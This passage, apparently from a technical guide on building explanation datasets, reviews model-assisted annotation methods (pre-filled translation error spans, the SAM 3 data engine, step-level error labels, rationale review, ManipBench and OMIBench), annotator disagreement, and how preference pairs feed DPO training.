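The rule assumes that accepted proposals are as good as drawn marks, which was not quite true here. Accepted boxes had an average IoU of 0.77 with boxes that people later drew for the same objects, compared with 0.87 between two drawn boxes. The difference had no practical effect on detectors trained on the two sets of boxes. But annotators had to learn the threshold for accepting a box. In their first training round, they accepted 15% of boxes that barely touched the object. After three rounds with feedback, they accepted fewer than 4% of boxes with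 an IoU between 0.3 and 0.6.

The rule also assumes that the annotator knows what to mark, such as the one guitar in the picture. When annotators must find an unknown number of errors, they spend most of the drawing time searching, and checking the model's proposals does not show them which errors the model missed.

### Pre-filled errors in translations

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a task of this kind. An annotator reads a source text and its translation, highlights each error, marks it as minor or major, and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. If the translation has left something out, the annotator highlights a dummy word that stands for missing text. A dataset of edited photographs could include a similar marker for objects an editor has removed.

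*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) compared ordinary ESA with a version in which a GPT-4-based system had already highlighted suspected errors. The texts were 207 English segments, averaging 18 words, from the 2023 round of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which ranks translation systems every year. Each segment had 13 German versions, one by a human translator. The annotators were professional translators and native speakers of German. They could delete, change or add highlights, and they always gave the final score themselves.

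| | ESA | Pre-filled ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 s | 52 s |
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Reported time per error span | 71 s | 31 s |
| Average final score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Agreement between annotators' scores (rank correlation) | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Seeded errors marked | 56% | 71% |

Pre-filling saves about 10% of the time per segment. The headline figure, that it more than halves the time per error span, overstates the benefit because most of the spans came from the model. GPT-4 alone marked 1.51 spans per segment, so an annotator who accepted them all after a five-second glance would take just over three seconds per span and contribute nothing. The figure of 71 seconds per span is also hard to reconstruct, since 58 seconds divided by 0.45 spans is 129. A fairer measure would be the time per finished segment at a given level of accuracy.

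The lower final scores don't show whether the extra spans were real errors. Annotators may have noticed faults they would otherwise have missed, or a page full of highlights may have made the same translation look worse. Some independent evidence suggests that unaided annotators miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025) compared WMT's ESA annotations with those of highly skilled translators using a more detailed protocol. The skilled translators marked 90% of the errors in WMT's annotations, but WMT's annotations included only 21% of the errors the skilled translators marked. So at least some of the extra spans in the pre-filled version are probably real errors. Zouhar and colleagues also found that the pre-filled version's scores for single segments matched an earlier expert annotation somewhat better than ordinary ESA scores did.

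To test whether annotators were still reading, the researchers garbled some translations and left the garbled words without a highlight. One read "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Annotators with pre-filled spans marked 71% of these seeded errors, compared with 56% for annotators who started from a clean text, so the highlights did not stop people from noticing gross errors elsewhere. But the scores from annotators with pre-filled spans were less sensitive to the errors. They scored the garbled version lower than the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for the other group. The seeded errors were also easy to spot, and did not include plausible mistranslations without a highlight, which would be a harder test of automation bias.

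Annotators accepted fewer of the model's spans after a seeded error. They accepted 84% in the document just before one and 73% in the document just after, although the model had not become any worse. Either they had been accepting too much before, or they then began to reject genuine errors, and the acceptance rates alone can't show which. The number of edits stayed level throughout the job, so there was no sign that annotators gradually gave up on checking, but this doesn't show how much they relied on the model from the start.

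When annotators resized a span, they made it smaller 79% of the time, so the model tended to highlight too much. Changing an error's severity took one click, but moving or resizing a span meant deleting it and marking it again. Zouhar and colleagues suggest telling annotators to leave roughly correct spans alone, because the exact position doesn't affect a translation's score, but this advice doesn't apply to a dataset that will train or test localisation.

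### Favoring recall, and its limits

Zouhar and colleagues deliberately chose a proposer that tends to mark too much, favoring recall (the share of true errors that it marks) over precision (the share of its marks that are true errors). A person can dismiss a false mark by looking at one place, but has to read everything to find a missed error.

Loison and colleagues made the same choice when they needed a model to pick the pages that annotators would read for each question. In a trial on 697 pairs of questions and pages, of which 103 were relevant, one model had 98% recall and 32% precision, and the other had 78% recall and 81% precision. The first flags about 316 pages to find 101 relevant ones, and the second flags about 99 to find 80. With the first model, annotators read about ten more pages for each additional relevant page. Loison and colleagues chose it because annotators would never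 have seen the pages that the second one missed. The second would be the better choice where reading an extra page takes a lot of effort and missing a relevant one does little harm.

A proposer that favors recall can still miss evidence that a person would find. In the translation study, GPT-4 marked no errors in 24% of segments, but annotators found errors in roughly one in eight of those. By the study's calculation, skipping all the unmarked segments would save almost a quarter of the budget and change the order of only one pair of translation systems. That is worthwhile when the goal is to rank systems, but in an explanation dataset it would leave roughly one in eight of the skipped items without evidence that a person could have added.

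Automatic systems miss a larger share of errors when they are measured against a higher standard. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, two systems, one a later version of the proposer in the pre-filling study, found 81% to 85% of the errors in WMT's annotations but only 33% to 44% of those the skilled translators marked. Newer proposers are much better. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a family of model evaluators whose best version detects error spans as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. With a proposer that good, an annotator may add little by searching again, so a project should test whether its annotators still improve on the draft.

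WMT has adopted ESA, but its protocol does not include the pre-filling. It used ESA for its main evaluation in 2024 and for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated in 2025. WMT (2026) switched to the contrastive form defined in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), in which annotators see several translations of the same text together, mark the errors in each, and score each translation in steps of five points. WMT probably leaves out model highlights partly because it also uses the human assessments to test automatic evaluators. Zouhar and colleagues warn against pre-filling for that purpose because it favors the evaluator that supplied the highlights. A related problem appears in their results, where both the GPT-4 proposer and the annotators who edited its highlights ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. A dataset for comparing how well models find evidence should likewise not start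 from the proposals of one of those models.

### The SAM 3 data engine

The largest effort to combine proposals with correction is the one behind SAM 3, a model from Meta that outlines every object in a picture matching a short phrase, such as "striped cat". Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, split the annotator's work into small tasks and then handed some of them to models. The pipeline works as follows:

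1. One model proposes phrases for an image, and another proposes a mask for each matching object.
2. In the mask check, an annotator accepts or rejects each mask, depending on its quality and whether it fits the phrase.
3. In the completeness check, an annotator decides whether the accepted masks cover every matching object.
4. If they do not, a person adds, removes or edits masks, using a tool that turns clicks into outlines. The person can also reject a phrase as too vague to mark.

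The completeness check directly addresses the weakness of pre-filled proposals, because someone has to look for what is missing as a separate task. For the road sign, the mask check would test whether the box round the snail is right, and the completeness check would test whether the altered lettering also has a box.

In the first phase, people did both checks on 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The researchers then used those yes-or-no decisions to train language models as verifiers, which took over both checks while people made the corrections. They also retrained SAM 3 on the new data several times, which improved the proposals. The mask verifier worked well on new kinds of images without further training, but the completeness verifier needed some human labels from each new domain, presumably because noticing that an object is missing requires knowing what it looks like.

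Carion and colleagues measured how many seconds of human work each phrase took under four versions of the process. They used fine-grained food and drink phrases, which neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on.

| | Person draws all masks | Person edits proposed masks | Separate checks, all by people | Separate checks, by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matches something in the image | 236 | 205 | 207 | 152 |
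| Phrase matches nothing | 71 | 70 | 30 | 6 |
| Actual mix (88.5% match nothing) | 90 | 86 | 50 | 23 |

Proposals alone reduced the average only from 90 seconds to 86. Most of the saving came from dividing up the work and then automating the checks, and most of it was on phrases that match nothing, such as the name of a dish that isn't in the picture. The researchers included many such phrases to teach the model when not to mark anything. If half the phrases matched, the same times would give averages of 154 seconds for drawing and 79 for the full pipeline, making the work about twice as fast instead of four times. For phrases that do match, the saving is 36%, which is the figure to use for a dataset in which nearly every item contains evidence. The comparison also assumes equal quality in all four columns, which Carion and colleagues infer from tests in which the verifiers did the two checks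 about as well as people or better.

In video, proposals made annotation slower. Annotators who drew everything themselves took 2,307 seconds per phrase, while those who went through the proposals and checks took 3,221, or 40% more. The second group also outlined 9% more objects, because the proposals drew attention to places they might have missed, but their time per object was still about 27% higher. Whether the more complete annotation is worth the extra money depends on what the dataset is for.

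### Marking the wrong step

An explanation of why a worked solution is wrong points to a step. The best-known early collection of step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. It contains about 800,000 human ratings of steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems, each marking a step as good, bad or neutral. For most of the collection, annotators stopped labelling a solution at the first bad step.

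It makes sense to stop labeling at the first error because later steps are hard to judge. A step may follow perfectly from the mistake and still be untrue, so the first error is much better defined. Marking it also adds little work, since an annotator without an answer key has to find a mistake anyway before calling a solution wrong. But the label omits later, unrelated errors, so it can't teach a model to find them.

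More recent work, such as *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, still has annotators label the first error but judge the final answer separately, so they can't stop at the first error.

Model proposals help less with finding the first wrong step in a solution than with drawing boxes. Suppose a model proposes that step 6 of a ten-step solution is the first wrong one. To confirm this, the annotator also has to verify steps 1 to 5, which is nearly all the work of finding the error without help. Under the earlier rule, almost every proposal would have to be right before the method saved time, because checking one takes about as long as annotating from scratch. Annotators may also be tempted to read only step 6, agree that it is wrong and miss an error in step 3. A safer design has the model flag every step it rates as possibly wrong, with a reason, and still requires the annotator to judge each step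 in order. IoU isn't useful for measuring agreement on step numbers, because they either match or don't, but a project can separately report how often annotators were one step apart.

Each step of an explanation can also point to its own location. *H-GRPO* (Peh, Roy and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about where things are in a picture. Each step consists of a small question, its answer and a box around the evidence. Asked whether an oven is to the left or right of a bowl, the model first locates the bowl, then the oven, and then compares their positions. People refined only 40 examples drafted by GPT-4o, and SAM 3 tightened the boxes. The researchers used these examples to choose the best of 12 prompts, generated 10,000 more examples with that prompt, and had three experts rate a random 100.

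A solution could equally well locate the oven before the bowl, so comparing solutions by step number would penalise a valid one. Peh and colleagues instead pair the steps of two solutions to maximise total similarity. A pair's similarity is the average of how close the questions are in meaning, how close the answers are, and the IoU of the boxes. They divide the total by the number of steps in the longer solution, so missing steps lower the score. If a two-step solution matches two of three reference steps with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, it scores 1.7 / 3, or 0.57.

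The results also show why someone has to check the boxes separately from the answers. On two of three tests, the training method that produced the best-placed boxes also produced the most correct answers. On the third, a model trained without a reward for its boxes got 72.2% of the answers right, while the model with the best-placed boxes got 67.8%. Filtering such data by final answer would therefore keep many records with correct answers but misplaced boxes.

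## Judging and repairing the reasoning

Once the box is in the right place, an annotator has to decide whether the text gives a good reason for the label. People interpret a question as broad as "Is this rationale rational?" differently. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues had people rate from 1 to 5 whether explanations of an AI system's predictions were accurate and grounded in the data. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.04 among both experts and laypeople, even though the researchers calculated it from only the three raters in each group who agreed most.

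Annotators can agree much more often on narrower questions. In *Defake-o3* (Deng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed flaws in AI-generated images, each with a box and a description. Three annotators then judged a proposal valid if the description matched what was in the box and the flaw was more typical of generated images than of real photographs. All three gave the same verdict on 89.4% of the proposals. On the other 10.6%, two of the three pairs of annotators disagreed, so about 7% of all pairs did. Roughly three quarters of the verdicts were "valid", so about 38% of pairs would disagree by chance, which puts alpha at about 0.8. Visible flaws are easier to check than statements about a prediction, so the narrower criteria probably explain only part of the difference.

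### Five questions

Five questions cover most of the problems a rationale can have. The table applies them to the two candidate rationales for the road sign. Candidate A cites the snail's flat fill and the bright patch behind the lettering, and candidate B cites a shadow falling the wrong way and an unnatural metal edge.

| Question | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Is each cited detail there? | Yes. | The edge is, but no shadow is visible. |
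| Is the claim about it true? | Yes. | No. The edge looks like ordinary metal. |
| Does it support the label? | The patch does. The flat fill is weaker evidence, because genuine signs also have flat figures. | A shadow falling the wrong way would, if there were one. |
| Is anything decisive missing? | No. | Yes, the bright patch. |
| Is anything irrelevant? | No. | Yes. An accurate description of the edge would say nothing about editing. |

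The annotator would keep A, perhaps with the bright patch mentioned first, and reject B. The order of the questions matters because someone who considered only whether B supports the label might accept it, since a shadow that falls the wrong way is good evidence of editing.

Reviewers can easily misjudge whether a cue supports the verdict, because some cues sound like evidence in any picture. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) examines the cues that models cite when they decide whether a portrait is real. When a model called a portrait too smooth, it was right 24.4 percentage points more often than usual if the portrait was AI-generated, but 77.6 points less often if it was real. The phrase accompanied the verdict "AI" whether or not that verdict was correct. Reviewers can test a cue by imagining the same sentence under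 a genuine photograph. "Smooth skin" fails this test because, as Deng and colleagues point out, heavily retouched photographs have it too.

Rejecting bad cues can also improve a model trained on the rest. Deng and colleagues' annotators rejected a quarter of the proposed flaws. A detector trained without the rejected flaws misclassified 11.7% of real photographs as fake, compared with 16.4% for one trained with them. But it missed slightly more fakes, 9.6% compared with 8.4%.

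Annotators can't check some of an explanation's claims against the item itself. The explanations in *MIC* (2026), a dataset of images that conflict with a written claim, depend on knowledge of the world. Two annotators therefore compared the main facts with official sources and fact-checking sites, and used Wikipedia as a supplement. Checking sources takes longer than looking at a picture, so a project should mark such claims before setting a time budget.

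The question about missing evidence needs the word "decisive", because people rarely list the same evidence. For *XPlainVerse* (2026), five annotators independently described every visible sign of manipulation in ten images, with the originals beside them. Their agreement was only 0.5 on one measure and 0.44 on the other. Ten images is a very small sample, but the result suggests that requiring every cue would reject most rationales, including those written by people.

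Irrelevant sentences do less harm than false ones, but they can make a weak rationale look thorough. The rubric in *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (2025) has one question on whether each point helps the argument and another on whether the argument is well formed, regardless of whether it is right. Teaching annotators this distinction is useful because they may otherwise give credit for good prose. A single acceptability rating won't capture it, since in Wiegreffe and colleagues' seven ratings, acceptability was more closely related to grammar than to support for the label.

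### Accept, edit, regenerate or escalate

Accepting a draft takes one click, so the record doesn't show whether the reader checked it carefully. Recording the answers to the five questions separately can provide more information, but it takes a few more clicks.

Editing suits a draft whose main reason is sound. But an edit can introduce a new error, so a second person should check it. In *SciGen-Verifier* (2026), which covers generated scientific images, two experts in the relevant field review each item. When the first expert rewrites a sentence, the item stays in the dataset only if the second approves the new version.

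Deleting a false claim can also leave behind text that depends on it. In Deng and colleagues' work, some steps of the proposer's written reasoning relied on flaws that the annotators later rejected. The researchers had another model rewrite the reasoning to fit the remaining evidence. The rewritten reasoning is a new proposal, so it also needs to be checked.

If the main reason is wrong, it is usually better to discard the draft than to repair it. A second draft tends to fail where the first did, so the annotator should add information to the prompt, such as the correct region, a reference solution or a note on what was false.

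An annotator who can't tell whether a claim is true should pass it to an expert. The form needs an "I don't know" button, because otherwise people will guess. This option need not create much extra work. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offered it to four judges of short explanations, who used it for 158 of 7,732 judgements, or 2%.

The amount of editing shows which drafts take a lot of work to repair, but counting changed characters measures it only crudely. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, timed four accounting experts as each corrected the same 200 model-written answers with a reference text at hand. Editing time had a correlation of 0.68 with the number of changed characters and 0.81 with a measure based on file compression. The compression measure counts the new phrases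 a compression program needs to store the edited answer when it already has the draft and the reference, so moving or pasting in a paragraph adds very little. On a set of translations, where the editing tool had no support for moving blocks of text, the two measures did about equally well.

### ManipBench: quick checks on 100,000 explanations

ManipBench is the dataset that Xu and colleagues built to train their detector, ManipShield. People established the evidence before a model wrote any text:

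1. Candidates trained for 30 minutes and then annotated 50 test images. The 23 whose boxes had an IoU above 0.7 with the experts' boxes joined the project.
2. Two annotators independently compared each edited image with the original. They boxed every noticeable change and chose the cues that gave it away, such as shape, text, texture or light.
3. If their boxes overlapped by less than 0.9 or differed in number, or if their cues conflicted, they discussed the image and annotated it again. Otherwise the project averaged their boxes.
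4. Five experts voted on each annotation, and the project dropped those with fewer than four votes. This removed 27%.
5. GPT-4o wrote an explanation from the boxes and cues.
6. At least two annotators independently reviewed the explanation. They could accept it, change or delete words, or ask for a new draft. If both approved, it became final.
7. If one of them revised it, three more annotators reviewed the new version. The process continued until at least three people agreed.

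Xu and colleagues report that the explanation stage took about 750 hours for 100,000 images, or 27 seconds per image. With two reviewers, each has at most 13.5 seconds to look at the image, read the text and decide. A revised explanation needs at least five people. If a fifth of the explanations were revised, each would get an average of 2.6 reviews of about 10 seconds, including the time spent rewriting.

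For comparison, Weber-Genzel and colleagues' judges each spent about 15 hours on 1,933 one-sentence explanations, or about 28 seconds per explanation. The crowdworkers in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study spent seven or eight seconds reading each explanation, so 13 seconds is possible. That is enough time to notice that a text describes the wrong object or leaves out a box, but not to check several specific claims against several regions of a detailed photograph.

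Before the 750 hours of review, drawing boxes and choosing cues took 1,800 hours and the expert vote took another 650, bringing the total to 3,200 hours, or 115 seconds per image. The reviewers started from evidence that other people had already checked, which makes their fast pace easier to defend.

But the cues are mostly broad categories. For the road sign, an annotator might draw the box and choose "texture" and "color", leaving GPT-4o to infer that the snail has a flat fill and that the patch behind the lettering is bright. Those details are the most likely to be wrong, and humans check them only in the quick final review. If the annotator also wrote a short note, such as "patch behind letters too bright", the reviewers could compare GPT-4o's text with it.

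The reported schedule is also hard to reconcile with the total of 1,800 hours. Xu and colleagues describe 15 sessions of at most 30 minutes each for the localisation work, which comes to at most 173 hours for 23 annotators unless they repeated the sessions many times. Timings are more reliable when they are recorded automatically. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* did this with a hidden stopwatch on each annotation.

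### OMIBench: full verification of worked solutions

*OMIBench* has only about 1,300 problems, but checking one can mean following a long derivation across several diagrams. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and a program kept those that reached the correct final answer. If none did, the model tried again with the reference solution or official answer in its prompt. The program also discarded solutions that were under 50 tokens or only restated the answer.

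All the annotators had trained to at least bronze-medal level and had to score 80% on a 30-item qualifying test. For each problem, they saw the correct answer, the reference solution if there was one, and the model's candidates. When no candidate was right, they saw three wrong ones instead, presumably so they could reuse any sound parts in a new solution.

The annotators checked whether each major step was valid, whether the calculations were right, whether any important step was missing, whether the reasoning led to the stated answer, and whether a competent reader could follow it. They then chose one of three actions:

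- **Minor edits** if only the wording or notation needed work.
- **Substantive revision** if the approach was right but a calculation was wrong or a step was missing.
- **Complete rewrite** if the reasoning was wrong or too confused to repair.

The guidelines told annotators to make the smallest change that would produce a good solution, but to rewrite when the existing structure made that difficult. This rule is sensible for long rationales because patching a badly organised proof can take longer than writing a new one.

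A second person then audited the result without knowing who had written it. If the two disagreed about correctness, or their quality ratings differed by at least two points out of five, a senior expert kept the original, adopted the auditor's version or rewrote the solution. Senior reviewers also rechecked a random 5% of the work every week. Agreement on correctness was high, with a kappa of about 0.86. The two reviews cost $5 per problem, so checking ManipBench's explanations at that price would have cost half a million dollars.

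A separate test in the same project shows why step-by-step checks are needed. People reviewed solutions that two models, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote for 100 of the problems, and found logical errors in 46% of the key steps. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but the filter on final answers can't catch them all.

It is unclear how much work the drafts saved. *OMIBench* reports a reduction in human effort of about 20% in one place and 60% in another, without timings for either. The lower figure may refer only to the second attempt with the answer in the prompt.

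### Who should judge

Feustel and colleagues compared nine AI experts with eleven laypeople. Both groups read dialogues about a loan decision or a diabetes risk prediction, then rated two answers to the user's question, one from a fixed template and one from an OpenAI model.

| Mean rating (1 to 5) | Experts: template | Experts: model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
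| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both the experts and the laypeople found the model's answers more coherent and useful than the templates. The experts rated them less factual, while the laypeople rated them slightly more factual. The laypeople's difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.42), so although Feustel and colleagues describe this as a reversal, it is safer to conclude that the laypeople didn't notice a difference that the experts saw. The raters in each group hardly agreed about factual correctness, so even the experts' average is a rough guide.

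The experts' doubts depended on the type of explanation. When the model restated facts from a text in its prompt, they rated its explanations as highly as the template's. When it had to interpret a chart showing how much each input had contributed to the prediction, its rating fell to 2.35, compared with 4.55 for the template. The researchers had reversed the chart's usual direction to make it easier for users, but the model sometimes read it in the usual direction. Someone who had never seen such a chart would be unlikely to notice the error.

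This suggests dividing the questions between laypeople and experts. Trained laypeople can check whether a cited detail is in a photograph and whether a sentence is irrelevant. Experts should judge questions of truth or support when the answer depends on specialist knowledge, unless the project can supply a reference that settles it. Even *OMIBench*'s contest-trained annotators could see the official answers.

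### Separating errors from disagreement

When two annotators give different reasons, one of them may be wrong, or both may be right. Jiang and colleagues found both situations in LiveNLI, a dataset in which people labelled sentence pairs and explained their own labels. In one pair, the first sentence says that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The second says that he has a very large following among pundits because of that view. Some people considered whether the following was large, and others whether air strikes were the reason for it. Annotators answered different questions about the same sentence in 28 of the 122 items. Six responses came from people who had plainly misread the text, and the labels alone would not have distinguished these errors from differences in interpretation.

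Weber-Genzel and colleagues turned this observation into a procedure. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons for each pair, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason.

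By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, or about 15%. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per item only from 1.76 to 1.50, which means much of the disagreement was real. The first round took each annotator about 26 hours and the second about 15, so the check added nearly 60% to the annotation time.

The result can depend on who has the final say. In one pair, the first statement is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that inserts can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5". On rereading, the annotator rejected that reason, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three judges accepted it, so a majority vote among them would have kept an error that its own author had recognised. But authors can also repeat their mistakes or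 be swayed by the other reasons on the screen, so it makes sense to record both the author's vote and those of the other judges.

Models can help find such errors, but how much they help depends on whose reasons they are given. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4 score the annotators' reasons, then ranked the labels by how doubtful they looked. Of the 100 most doubtful labels, 46 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Ranking the labels by the other annotators' votes instead put 46 or 47 errors in the top 100.

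*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) instead had four open-weight models write the reasons and then judge them. The models produced reasons for almost every label, including ones that no annotator had chosen. Only 12 to 31 of the top 100 labels in their rankings were errors. The models are now old, but the method is probably part of the problem too, because a model's own argument for a label can't show that an annotator chose it by misreading the text.

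In *EVADE*, the models gave their reasons average scores of 0.71 to 0.85 when judging them one at a time, but 0.50 to 0.73 when they saw all their reasons for an item together. A project designing a review screen could test whether people also become stricter when they can compare reasons.

Zuo and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the human labels, with and without the labels that models had marked as errors. Removing those labels improved F1, a measure of how often the classifier picks the right label, in all 24 comparisons, but it brought the predicted split between labels closer to the votes of 100 crowdworkers in only one of them. Removing the errors found by people made both results worse. The crowdworkers' votes include mistakes and minority readings, so these results don't show that the models were better at finding errors. A project should use model flags to decide which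 labels people recheck first, rather than to delete labels automatically.

### When to keep several rationales

If people choose the same label for different reasons, keeping one rationale per label loses information. Even one person's reasons can change while the label stays the same. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five annotators judged the same statements once against a text and once against an image. Of 850 explanation pairs from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed, 157 had the same label but a different reason.

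In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested how well model-written explanations can replace human ones as a source of this variety. They gave a language model a sentence pair with a few explanations and had it predict how 100 crowdworkers had split among the three labels. The table shows the average error for Llama 3, measured by KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

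| What the model received | Error |
|---|---|
| Sentence pair only | 0.259 |
| Human explanations of the labels people chose | 0.238 |
| Model explanations of the labels people chose | 0.234 |
| One model explanation for each possible label | 0.295 |

Model-written explanations worked as well as human ones for predicting votes when they followed labels that people had chosen. Without those labels, they made the predictions less accurate than using no explanations. The human labels showed which readings people held, so the model only had to supply reasons for them. Model explanations that follow human labels are therefore good substitutes for human ones for this purpose, but they are not evidence of why a particular person voted as they did.

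Selecting only the rationales that one reviewer likes may also reduce variety. An annotator in the same study judged 1,581 model explanations, and the ones they rejected led to slightly better predictions than the ones they accepted. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rejected explanations were more varied. The differences were tiny and came from one person's judgement, so they don't justify keeping false explanations, but they are a reason to ask whether a rationale is wrong or just different from what the reviewer would have written.

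A project should keep several rationales when each passes the five questions and they differ in substance, for example by citing different evidence, reading an ambiguous sentence differently or solving a problem by another method. If they differ only in wording, the clearest one is enough. For the road sign, one rationale can cite both the flat fill and the bright patch, because they support the same conclusion and anyone can see both. The two readings of "I'm so sick of summer" should stay separate, because merging them would create an explanation that nobody gave.

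The dataset should store each rationale with its label, its author's identifier and the individual votes. The identifier matters because annotators differ in which labels they tend to choose, as *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports. The votes can be useful in training. When two of three annotators had accepted a flaw, Deng and colleagues gave it a target of 0.67, so that their model could learn which cues were doubtful. Saving the original draft with every edited version is also worthwhile, since the two can later form a preference pair.

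## Choosing between answers and training on the choices

Annotators can turn a poor draft into a preference pair for training by correcting it or choosing another draft over it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people can often compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one. Choices are therefore easy to collect, but they provide little information.

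### What a choice records

When an annotator prefers candidate A to candidate B for the road sign, the record shows only that A is better than B. A score would also show how good A is, and an edit would show what is wrong with B. If the proposer had instead written B and a third rationale that cites a blurred sky, when the sky is sharp, the annotator would have to pick one of two false rationales. The record would look the same as it does when the annotator prefers A.

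Training on such a record can make a model worse. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of pairs in which the winning answer deserves 8 out of 10 and the losing answer 6. A model whose own answers deserve 9 would get worse by imitating the winning answers. This problem occurs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. A model weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of its winning answers, so they may be poor examples for Llama to copy.

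The form therefore needs a "both bad" button and a "tie" button. When both answers are bad, the annotator can correct the better one, which produces a new pair with a good preferred answer. This is probably a good use of time, because *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the preferred answers affects the trained model more than the quality of the rejected ones. Without a tie button, annotators' guesses would look like real preferences. Ties are harder to train on because the standard method needs a winner, although *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts it. A project that leaves ties out of training should still keep them in the dataset.

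A choice also doesn't record how much better the winner is. One solution is to collect scores and derive the pairs from them. In *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025), which describes a speech-editing model, annotators rated 20 candidates per prompt from 1 to 5, and the developers kept only pairs more than 3 points apart. If the scores were whole numbers, every remaining pair had a 5 and a 1. Such pairs are almost certainly in the right order, but they probably teach a model to avoid obvious faults more than subtle ones.

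### From a choice to a training signal

The statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed the usual model of such choices in 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden quality score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 0.73 probability. Lowering both scores by ten leaves these probabilities unchanged, so they don't show whether both answers are bad.

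Developers used to train one model to predict $r$ from people's choices, then use reinforcement learning to make a second model write answers with a high $r$ without drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed that they can skip the separate scoring model. For any given scores, the best model satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

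Here $x$ is the item with its question, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model writes that answer. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let $h(y)$ be the log-ratio, which is the natural logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely. Solving for $r$ gives

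$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Both answers in a pair belong to the same item, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,h_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the model being trained, and $h_\theta$ is that model's log-ratio. The preferred answer is $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "losing"). Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over all pairs.

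Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has moved the log-ratio from 0 to +2 for candidate A and to −3 for candidate B. The model is now about seven times as likely to write A as it was before training, and about a twentieth as likely to write B. The bracket equals 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5, so the preference probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62 and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. Before training, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

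A pair's influence on the next update is proportional to one minus its preference probability, a factor that has fallen here from 0.5 to 0.38. The pairs with the most influence are those the model still ranks opposite to the annotator's choice. In some of these, the annotator clicked on the wrong answer, so careless choices do damage out of proportion to their number.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give a loss of 0.47, although the model would have become less likely to write either answer. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that this often happens when the two answers are similar, and that the model then shifts towards other answers. A corrected rationale usually resembles its draft, so this could be a problem for pairs made by correction. But *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that similarity in the model's internal representations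 predicts the problem, while the number of changed words does not in general. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using a version of DPO that adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. At the least, a project can track the preferred answers' log-ratios during training and stop if they fall.

DPO is still used. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, describes DPO training on more than 200,000 pairs judged by a language model.

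### Three ways to make a pair

| | Judged pair | Correction pair | Opposed-prompt pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Two samples for the same item | A draft before and after correction | One prompt that argues for the true label and one that argues for the false label |
| Human work | Read both and choose | Find and repair the faults | None, if the label is known |
| Difference between the answers | Anything that varies between samples | Mainly the repaired parts | The verdict and nearly every claim |
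| Main risk | Both may be bad, or the winner may win on style | The repair may add polish or leave faults | Nobody has checked the preferred reasons |

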